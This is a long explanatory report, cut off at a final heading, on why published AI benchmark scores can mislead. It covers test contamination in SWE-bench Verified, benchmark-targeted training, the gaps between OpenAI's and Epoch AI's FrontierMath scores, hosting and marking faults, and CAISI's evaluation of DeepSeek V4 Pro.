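The programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the human-written fixes for them, come from public projects. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

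To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of both the fix and the problem statement. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases.

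OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. A model that remembers the original fix knows the name, so faulty tests like this one lower other models' scores and give it an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a later version of the software that introduced the setting the hidden test checked for.

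These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the benchmark's projects by rewording the problem statements, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting some of it, without changing what the programs do. For example, a component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

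The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. Success rates held up, although the models needed more steps. This control serves the same purpose as Heron's reference models, but uses other tasks instead of other models.

Renaming everything leaves one doubt, because it stops a model from using both its memory of the answers and its general familiarity with a well-known project. A human programmer would have that familiarity too, and it is useful in real work. If the newer tasks came from less famous projects, the models had less familiarity to lose. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment that helps separate memory from familiarity. Models could recall the relevant file's location for up to 76% of the benchmark's tasks, but they could also do so in up to 53% of cases for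 files from outside the benchmark. The second figure suggests that the first doesn't come only from memory of the test.

A model's predecessor can serve as the reference model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro knew the hidden grading rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model stated all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This match alone is weak evidence, because textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice. But while solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that the task didn't mention on 9 of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi K3 did so on only 1. An AI judge counted the cases, and some may be lucky guesses by a better model.

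OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later reported that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either real progress or overfitting could produce such a rise.

### Does training for a coding benchmark help with other coding?

Some developers openly train models on records of AI agents fixing the kind of problem found in SWE-bench. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such models with the versions they started from. The training had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. In the new tests, the models had to write, complete or repair pieces of Django, which supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified, and solve programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench.

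The specially trained models did worse in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10. Coin flips would produce a split at least that unfavourable about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the training did harm. Two of the models had trouble following the required answer format, and without them the count is 11 worse and 9 better. It is much clearer that the training brought no large benefit. Six of the seven models improved at writing new code, but by less than 5 points, and most became worse at completing and repairing it.

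Shibaev and colleagues tested small, openly downloadable models, with one attempt per task, so their results may not apply to the leading models, which are trained on a far wider range of material. The results also don't strictly show overfitting, because completing half-written code is a different kind of task from fixing a reported problem, and the seven models might do very well on new problems of the kind they were trained for. The study does undermine the broader claim that a higher SWE-bench score means a model is better at programming in general.

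### Benchmark gains and merged work

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared benchmark gains with programmers' output. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within seven days.

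That share was only 1.4 points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also examined programmers who chose to upgrade to newer Claude models. Across five upgrades, the share of changes merged fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Where SWE-Bench Pro scores were published, the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher. Changes merged per week rose by 2.4%, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful increase is still possible.

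Merges are a limited measure of how much a model helps programmers. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmers themselves had merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge usually meant that the programmer was satisfied, which is some evidence that the work was useful but little evidence of its quality. Before the upgrades, programmers were already merging 94.5% of their changes within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 5.5 percentage points. Merges also don't measure the time programmers spend instructing the model or correcting its code. If Fable 5 halved that time and programmers did no extra work with the time saved, the number of merged changes would stay the same.

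Hua suspects that programmers mostly gave the models work that the older ones could already do. If so, the gains on SWE-Bench Pro could be entirely real and still make no difference on ordinary tasks. Showing overfitting would require finding a smaller gain on new tasks that are as hard as the benchmark's. Measuring merged work instead tests whether a higher score means more finished work, which may matter more to a buyer.

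### What only the developer can check

Many of these arguments would be shorter if outsiders could search the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 30 language models and found that developers had reported the overlap between training data and tests for only 9. For four of these, the developers had released the data, so anyone could check. For the other five, they had published their methods and statistics. Outsiders had no direct way to measure the overlap for the remaining 21, although three more developers supplied information after the researchers contacted them.

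When training data is open, researchers can trace how test questions got into it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, found that some benchmarks had taken their questions from the internet, some websites had copied questions from benchmarks, and blogs and papers had quoted them as examples. Most of the leaked entries included the answer.

Without access to the training data, an outsider has to test the model itself for memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a common method, which is to give the model the first 60% of a question and check whether it can complete the question, or even answer it, without seeing the rest. Success can be strong evidence that the model was trained on the test questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, the Baidu model that recited most of HumanEval, also recited 80% of GSM8k's test problems with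 their answers. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was the highest of four models, but it fell to the lowest when recited questions earned no credit.

Failure to recite a dataset is much weaker evidence than success, because a model may be unable to recite data it has seen. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied such tests to well-known data tables. The models could reproduce almost nothing of the *Titanic* passenger list, although it is so widely copied that they had very probably seen it. On another famous table, of iris flowers, one model completed 182 of 250 rows and another completed 5. The tests offer no rule for how many rows are enough to show contamination.

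A complete search of the training data can still miss overfitting. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* studies benchmaxxing with artificial questions that resemble a benchmark's. The usual filters for copies and near-copies don't catch these questions. A search can also find leaked questions that did not affect the model's score, as may have happened with Mistral Large.

The most direct way to check for overfitting is to train the same model twice, with and without the suspect material, and compare how far each version's benchmark score exceeds its score on unseen questions of similar difficulty. *Spiky Intelligence* did this with models of several sizes. Heron's developer could do it too, though for a large model a second training run might cost more than the answer is worth to the company. The outside tester lacks the data and the means to repeat the training, and can only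 add new questions and reference models.

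## What besides overfitting can make the two figures differ?

If a developer and an outside tester run the same model on the same questions, overfitting should raise both scores, so it can't explain a gap between them. Heron scored 80% in its developer's run and 78% in the rerun, but for some real models the two figures are 15 or 20 points apart. Usually the developer and the tester used different versions of the model, gave it different amounts of computing power, or graded its answers differently.

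### The FrontierMath dispute

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, which it had not yet released, could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. Most rival models solved about 2%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

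A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. When OpenAI (2025) released it in January, the company reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it used its highest reasoning setting and could run Python code. OpenAI called this figure provisional. Epoch measured 11%.

The gaps are 15 points for o3 and 21 for o3-mini. Given the number of problems, each gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance does not plausibly explain either.

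OpenAI and Epoch disagreed less than these figures suggest. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements had each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch also noted that its 10% for o3 matched the lower score OpenAI had published (Gülen, 2025). So Epoch had roughly reproduced OpenAI's lower score for both models. The main puzzle is why OpenAI's two scores were so far apart.

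### A different version of the model

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April from the one it had announced in December. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general. Meta also ranked one version of Llama 4 and released another.

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, tested both versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its own benchmark of reasoning puzzles. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% or 88%, depending on how much computing power it used. The released version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. ARC Prize ran all these tests, so a change of tester can't explain the drop.

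The drop of at least 23 points combines the effects of a different model, less computing and less training on the benchmark. OpenAI told ARC Prize that users of the released model could not get as much computing per answer as the December version had used. It also said that it had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released version on it directly. The drop makes it plausible that the change of version also lowered o3's FrontierMath score, but doesn't show by how much.

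Reflection 70B is a more extreme case, because outsiders could not establish which model had produced the published scores. Matt Shumer, head of the software company HyperWrite, released it in September 2024 and called it the world's best open model. It was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and he reported that it scored 89.9% on MMLU. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the downloadable version and got a lower MMLU score than for the original Llama model.

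Shumer said the upload had gone wrong, and he gave testers access to a private copy. Artificial Analysis got better results from that copy, but they were still not as good as the original claims. It also could not verify what it was testing. Some users suspected the private service was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. In October he published a review that found a bug in the evaluation code had inflated two mathematics scores. Correcting the bug reduced one of them from about 80% to 71%.

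That bug cannot explain the low MMLU score that outsiders got from the downloadable files. Either a faulty upload or an inflated claim could explain it. Good results from a private service don't help testers decide between the two unless they can confirm which model the service is running.

### More computing per answer

A model that reasons for longer before answering usually gets more problems right. When OpenAI announced o3, the company's research chief, Mark Chen, said the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computation on each problem.

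ARC Prize's tests show the effect of computing more clearly because they varied the amount used by a single version of the model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the December version of o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's spending limit and 87.5%, about 12 points higher, with 172 times as much computing.

Extra attempts can also raise a score. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by a European AI Office employee writing in a personal capacity, cites a score of 20% for o3-mini with eight tries at each problem, at least twice OpenAI's lower figure for the model. But OpenAI described the 32% as a first-attempt score, so repeated tries probably don't explain that score.

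Longer reasoning is a better explanation. Glazer had seen the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run and described it as extremely long. The model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack. Glazer was fairly sure the public could not get this level of performance from o3-mini.

Epoch's limit on the number of tokens a model could use may have contributed to the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to one million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly exceeding the old one. Epoch tested o3 and o3-mini before that change, but it is unclear whether the old limit lowered their scores.

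### Different tools and prompts

OpenAI mentioned a Python tool when it reported 32% for o3-mini, and its lower figure came from tests without tools. Epoch got 11%, but its harness also lets models write and run Python code, so access to Python can't be the whole explanation for the gap. OpenAI's tool may have been better. In Epoch's harness, each piece of code has to finish within 30 seconds, and nothing carries over from one piece to the next.

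Another of OpenAI's results for o3-mini shows how much a harness can matter. On the same SWE-bench Verified tasks and at the same high reasoning setting, the model scored 39% with Agentless, a public harness, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. This 22-point difference is about as large as the FrontierMath gap, though the internal harness may also have used more computing.

The interface a tester uses to send requests can also affect the result. Epoch AI cites a claim by the Chinese company MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, when run through MiniMax's own interface instead of the standard one most testers use. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. An outside tester who runs many companies' models through one common interface may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage, even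 though this seems the fairest method.

### Different questions

OpenAI appears to have used an early set of 180 FrontierMath problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. If the later set includes all the early problems, this difference could explain at most part of the gap. At 32%, o3-mini solved about 58 of the 180 problems. Even if it had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored 20% on the later set, well above the 11% Epoch measured. For o3, the same calculation gives 45 solved problems and a score of about 16%, compared with Epoch's 10%.

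The real effect was probably much smaller. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the problems in the hardest group. If all 110 additional problems had been that hard, its score should have fallen only from 32% to about 30%. This estimate assumes that difficulty mattered as little in Epoch's tests as in OpenAI's. It may have mattered more, since Epoch found that o3-mini on its medium setting did much better on the easiest group than on the other two.

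The same kind of calculation helps when one side leaves out some questions. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had trouble setting up the rest. If o3-mini had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have fallen from 61% to 58%, so the omission can explain at most 3 points of any gap.

### How much each explanation accounts for

| Explanation | o3: over 25% against about 10% | o3-mini: over 32% against 11% |
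|---|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI confirmed a difference, with an unknown effect on FrontierMath | No confirmed difference |
| Computing | Probably large, since OpenAI said it used aggressive settings | Probably large, since the reasoning was extremely long |
| Tools and prompts | Unknown | Possibly large, since they changed another score by up to 22 points |
| Problem set | At most about 10 of the 15 points | At most about 12 of the 21 points, and probably about 2 |

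Differences in computing and the harness therefore probably explain most of the gap for o3-mini. For o3, the change of version is a third likely cause. Outsiders can't determine more exactly how much of the gap each cause explains. Epoch AI received only some of o3-mini's written reasoning from OpenAI, and did not receive the code OpenAI used for the test.

OpenAI got its higher figures under conditions that were not available to customers, so the 10% figure would have been more useful to someone choosing a model in April 2025.

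### A faulty hosting service

When a developer lets anyone download a model, many companies run it on their own computers and sell access. The model's results can differ noticeably from one company to another.

In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner describes tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, soon after its release in 2025. The model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond through Amazon's Bedrock service than through the best host. It also scored about 10% lower on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 4.9% lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The GPQA figures came from 16 runs on the same questions, so random variation would be about one point at most, too little to explain the 6.3-point gap. The results later improved, which suggests that the services were at fault rather than the model.

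To find the causes, Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else constant. Some hosts refused requests that arrived too quickly. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, sometimes because they allowed shorter answers than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and several hosts didn't allow that many. When Epoch used Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, the reasoning effort setting didn't reach Bedrock, so the model scored the same on low, medium and high.

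In this experiment, Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids when publishing scores. Its results therefore overstate how much hosting affects careful testers' scores, but not how much it affects customers, who also experience the failures.

New models were affected most. Hosts ran the newly released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Hosts usually fix such faults over time, but outside testers want to publish results soon after a release, when the faults are most common. Willison partly blames developers, who tend to release an open model with loose instructions for running it on one platform and leave other companies to work out the rest.

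Testing a model through its developer's own service is the safest way to avoid hosting faults, but a tester with secret questions may not want to send them to the developer. Epoch therefore ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through another host, Fireworks. The model did equally well through both services on public benchmarks, but so many requests to Fireworks failed that Epoch retried a random sample of 100 problems until they all finished. Using a sample made the score less precise but did not bias it. Testers can now compare hosts of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on an accuracy index from Artificial Analysis, which lists 15 of them.

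### Errors in marking

A developer and an independent tester can publish very different scores for a model even when it gives them the same answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks totalling 48,662 questions. They ran ten models through the benchmarks' official procedures and measured how much each fault they found changed a score.

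In one task from CTI-Bench, a model has to identify the weakness behind a reported software vulnerability. The marking program could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Gemma-4, an open model from Google, and both were correct. The program left the unreadable answers out of the total, so it reported a score of 2/2, or 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

| Benchmark and model | What the procedure did | Score | Score after the change |
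|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | Left unreadable answers out of the total | 100% | 0.2% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Limited answers to five tokens | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Stopped the model at its first line break | 0% | 85.9% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Required an exact match instead of a matching beginning | 0.3% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.4 did not answer any of the SecEval questions. Microsoft's hosting service rejected every request because the token limit was set below the required minimum of 16, and it returned error messages instead. The marking program searched those messages for the letters of the answer options and occasionally found the right one by accident, which produced the 0.3%.

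Correcting only the total changes Gemma-4's score from 100% to 0.2%, which is hardly a better measure of what the model knows about software weaknesses. Berriche and colleagues also built a standard harness, in which an AI judge finds the intended answer even if its format is unusual. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% with that harness.

The same problem affected ARC Prize's test of the released o3 on its high reasoning setting. The model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and was right on 82% of those. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize left both figures off its leaderboard, partly because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so the 37 were not a fair sample.

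Faults as large as those in the table are rare. Scores from strict and lenient methods of finding the answer differed by up to 79.7 points, but the median difference among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Another tester might also reasonably disagree with some choices in the standard harness, such as whether to give credit for a partly correct answer.

The changes still affected comparisons between models. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark when Berriche and colleagues switched to the standard harness. Outsiders often lack the information to repeat a test exactly. Forty-four of the 72 settings the audit examined were impossible to reproduce from the documentation alone. One benchmark's paper specified some randomness in the model's answers, but the benchmark's published program used none, and this difference changed one model's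 score by 40 points. A developer who followed the paper and a tester who ran the program could both claim to have used the official method.

### When the outside tester is wrong

A tester's questions and answer key can also be wrong. Several of these faults would lower an independent score and make an accurate developer look dishonest.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 both came from versions with uncorrected errors, so the errors are not an obvious reason for the gap between them, but they made both scores less exact measures of mathematical ability than they appeared. In an earlier correction, in January 2026, Epoch found that its marking program had rejected correct answers that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gave to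 one problem.

Failed requests can also lower an independent score. When Epoch first tested a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, requests for 21 of the 290 problems failed repeatedly for technical reasons, and Epoch counted those problems as wrong. The model scored 10%. Solving all 21 would have raised its score to 17%, but at a 10% success rate it would probably have solved only about two, which would have added less than a percentage point.

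An error in the answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. On a test of 50 questions, each such error would lower a model's score by 2 points. These errors matter more as models improve. Suppose that 4% of a key's answers are wrong. A model that can solve 30% of the questions will lose about 1 point, which is small compared with what it loses through real mistakes. A model that can solve 95% will lose almost 4 points, so errors in the key will account for over 40% of its apparent mistakes. A gap of a few points near the top of the scale may therefore be due more to flaws in the test than to anything the developer did.

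Testers usually find such errors by rechecking good models' answers that were marked wrong, which works only moderately well. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check of 998 of these questions found that the key was wrong for 238, while for 653 the key was right and the models were wrong. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can also bias the result, since it can only raise a score. A fair review would also include some answers marked right.

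### Different patients in the sepsis case

A developer's figure can also fail to hold because the people who use a system differ from those the developer tested it on. A well-known medical example is a model sold by Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a figure of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. At the alert level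 studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

The Michigan patients may have differed from those in the three health systems whose data Epic used to build the model. But the timing of the risk scores seems to have mattered more. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, since a warning is of little use afterwards. When they also included scores from the first three hours after onset, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have ordered tests or treatment, which makes sepsis much easier to recognise from a patient's record.

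Both calculations used the same patients and model, so most of the shortfall can be explained without a difference in population. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model should still rely on the lower figure, because the hospital needs the warning before sepsis begins.

### How large the differences usually are

Disputed scores are a poor guide to typical gaps because they attract attention by being unusual. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores covered eight models, seven of which had a figure from their own developer. The figure for the eighth, Mistral Large, came from another tester whose result the company had endorsed. The seven gaps averaged +1.1 points, and six were positive, but the average was only about one standard error from zero. Epoch's own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could easily have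 missed a developer that overstated its score by 3 or 4 points.

GPQA Diamond involves no tools. The differences of 20 points or more came from tasks where the model used tools or from procedures that failed for a particular model.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers published on 148 benchmarks. For 13 of these benchmarks, they matched 824 measurements by Artificial Analysis to the developer's score for the same model. They used the pairs to study how much weight to give a repeated measurement when combining many benchmarks into one ranking. They have released the developers' scores, so other researchers could subtract the independent ones and estimate the typical gap far better than seven models allow.

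Such an estimate would still combine all the causes of the gap, because developers and independent testers may have used different settings. Lin and Lin found unresolved differences in settings even among the developers' own scores, on 38 of the 148 benchmarks. Without those benchmarks, their rankings predicted results on other benchmarks slightly better, with the average correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.81. The change in the set of benchmarks may also have contributed to the improvement.

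### Checking one cause at a time

A tester who finds a large gap can look for its cause by starting with the checks that need the fewest resources. Berriche and colleagues distinguish between re-marking saved answers and asking the model for new ones. Marking the same answers in two ways shows exactly how much the marking affects the result, whereas new answers also vary by chance. The tester should therefore finish checking the saved answers before running the model again.

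1. Confirm that both sides tested the same version of the model. If they didn't, ask the developer to test the version it released.
2. Count the missing, cut-off and unreadable answers, and calculate the score with and without them. Check by hand a sample of the answers marked right and a sample of those marked wrong.
3. Compare the two scores on only the questions that both sides used.
4. Run a public benchmark through the developer's own service and through the host used for the test. If the scores differ, change the host.
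5. Give the model the same reasoning setting, token limit and number of attempts as the developer did.
6. Use the developer's prompts and tools.
7. If a gap remains, check whether chance could explain it, and whether the developer picked its score from several runs.

The tester should change one thing at a time and keep each change before making the next. Suppose a second tester reruns Heron's old benchmark and gets 60%, although its developer reported 80%. The check might go like this:

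| Change | Score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +20 |
| Read answers in unusual formats | 65% | +15 |
| Use the developer's own service | 68% | +12 |
| Raise the token limit | 75% | +5 |
| Use the developer's prompts and tools | 78% | +2 |

The split of 7 points for the token limit and 3 for the host may depend on the order in which the tester made the changes. If the original host cut off long answers, raising the token limit first would have gained nothing, and changing the host afterward would have seemed to account for all 10 points. The tester can check for this by undoing one change at the end. If going back to the original host lowers the score by 10 points rather than 3, the two causes overlap, and it's better to report their combined effect.

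For o3, the check would have stopped at the first step, because Epoch could not test the December version once OpenAI had released a different one. For o3-mini, it would have reached the fifth and sixth steps, where Epoch lacked OpenAI's settings and code. OpenAI could have continued the check by running o3-mini in its own harness with Epoch's token limit. If the score had fallen from 32% to near 11%, the difference in computing would have been the main cause of the gap. If it had stayed near 32%, the cause would have been OpenAI's tools and prompts or the set of problems.

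## What have public authorities found when they checked developers' figures?

Epoch AI could not finish its check of o3-mini because OpenAI had the settings and the code. A government body might get further if it has its own computers, money to withhold or the power to demand documents. In the cases below, from 2025 and 2026, the disputes were about what accurate scores meant, and no authority found that anyone had invented a score.

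### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lets anyone download the model, so CAISI could run it on cloud computers it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely.

According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's published results indicated that V4 Pro was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own results indicated that it was similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

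CAISI used nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Harder science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
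| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Two of these benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use hidden tasks. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not released it. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles belong to ARC Prize, which calls them "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen them. CAISI regards both sets as uncontaminated.

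To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A computer finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the record of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, the formula is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability at 800, Opus 4.6's at 999 and GPT-5.5's at 1260, each with a margin of just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI fitted 35 models this way and estimated the lag of about eight months by plotting the leading ones by release date.

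### How the choice of benchmarks changes the picture

V4 Pro scored on average 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks in the table, but about 16 points lower on the last three. CAISI measured all the scores itself, so differences between testers can't explain the contrast. A developer who published only the first six results could report every number accurately and still leave readers thinking the two models were equally good.

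This is partly because easy tests hide differences in ability. If V4 Pro solves 95% of a set of equally difficult tasks, the same formula predicts 98.4% for Opus 4.6 and 99.6% for GPT-5.5. A large difference in ability then produces a gap of less than five points, which ordinary luck could hide. The three mathematics competitions are now tests of this kind.

Models also have different strengths, which matters even when a test is hard. Suppose Heron and a rival are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the difference between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 8 points. If Heron's developer publishes only the eight benchmarks where Heron does best, Heron should lead by about 7 points on those and trail by about 5 on the other twelve. If these are real differences in ability, a tester who reruns the eight published benchmarks will confirm the lead. Collecting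 more data on those eight won't show that the models are equal on average, because that requires results from the other twelve.

CAISI says that DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report, but does not say that it did so to mislead. A developer might choose its benchmarks for innocent reasons, such as to report the same ones as its rivals.

V4 Pro might also have scored lower on hidden tasks because it had trained on the public ones. Software engineering allows the fairest check because it has one public and one hidden benchmark. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the hidden PortBench. But PortBench scores have standard errors of roughly 4 to 5 points, so the 11-point difference between the two gaps is only about 1.5 standard errors. The two benchmarks also test different kinds of programming. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of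 overfitting, though fairly good evidence that V4 Pro was worse than Opus 4.6 at the PortBench tasks.

### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench for faulty tasks or features that might favor American models, though CAISI has promised a detailed description. CAISI's conclusion doesn't depend on PortBench alone, since V4 Pro also scored 17 points below Opus 4.6 on ARC Prize's puzzles and 14 points below it on the hacking challenges. The hacking result is less certain than it appears, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of those challenges and estimated the full score statistically.

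Hidden tasks may also be less well hidden from some developers than from others. CAISI said in a later assessment that it runs Chinese models on its own servers but accesses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through commercial cloud services, so the tasks leave its computers when it tests those two companies' models. There is no sign that anyone has trained on the tasks, but using new ones for each evaluation would remove the doubt.

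CAISI could have chosen benchmarks that made V4 Pro look bad, just as a developer can choose flattering ones. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select them by their results. That rules out dropping benchmarks on which V4 Pro did well, but not choosing subjects where DeepSeek's models were already known to be weak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had reported in September 2025 that earlier DeepSeek models trailed American ones most in software engineering and hacking, though a government also has good reason to test those subjects.

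The "eight months" figure also depends partly on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, so the single set of abstract puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics competitions together, and the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst carried half the weight. V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in a plain average of the nine differences, and 7.7 points behind if each subject counts equally. These are simple averages, not CAISI's ability estimates. Neither weighting is wrong. The "eight months" figure also reduces each model to one number, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed two to describe most of the variation in published scores.

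One of CAISI's own charts is selective. It shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside benchmarks from CAISI's set on which V4 Pro lags. A reader who sees only that chart will underestimate V4 Pro, but the full table is on the same page.

The comparison models are also open to question. The table of scores omits GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro supposedly resembles, so readers can't compare the two benchmark by benchmark. For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that were much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, but a comparison with one model is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

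CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. The White House's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its duties include assessing the AI of "adversaries". When NIST published the September 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Readers might reasonably wonder whether the centre would publish a result that contradicted him.

It has published some results that don't fit that message. The 2025 evaluation found that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but the 2026 evaluation found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on most benchmarks. V4 Pro also beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in the table above. National interest seems more likely to have affected the choice of subjects and the wording of the headline than the scores. A testing body in another country could check this by running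 the public benchmarks along with hidden tasks of its own.

### GLM-5.2

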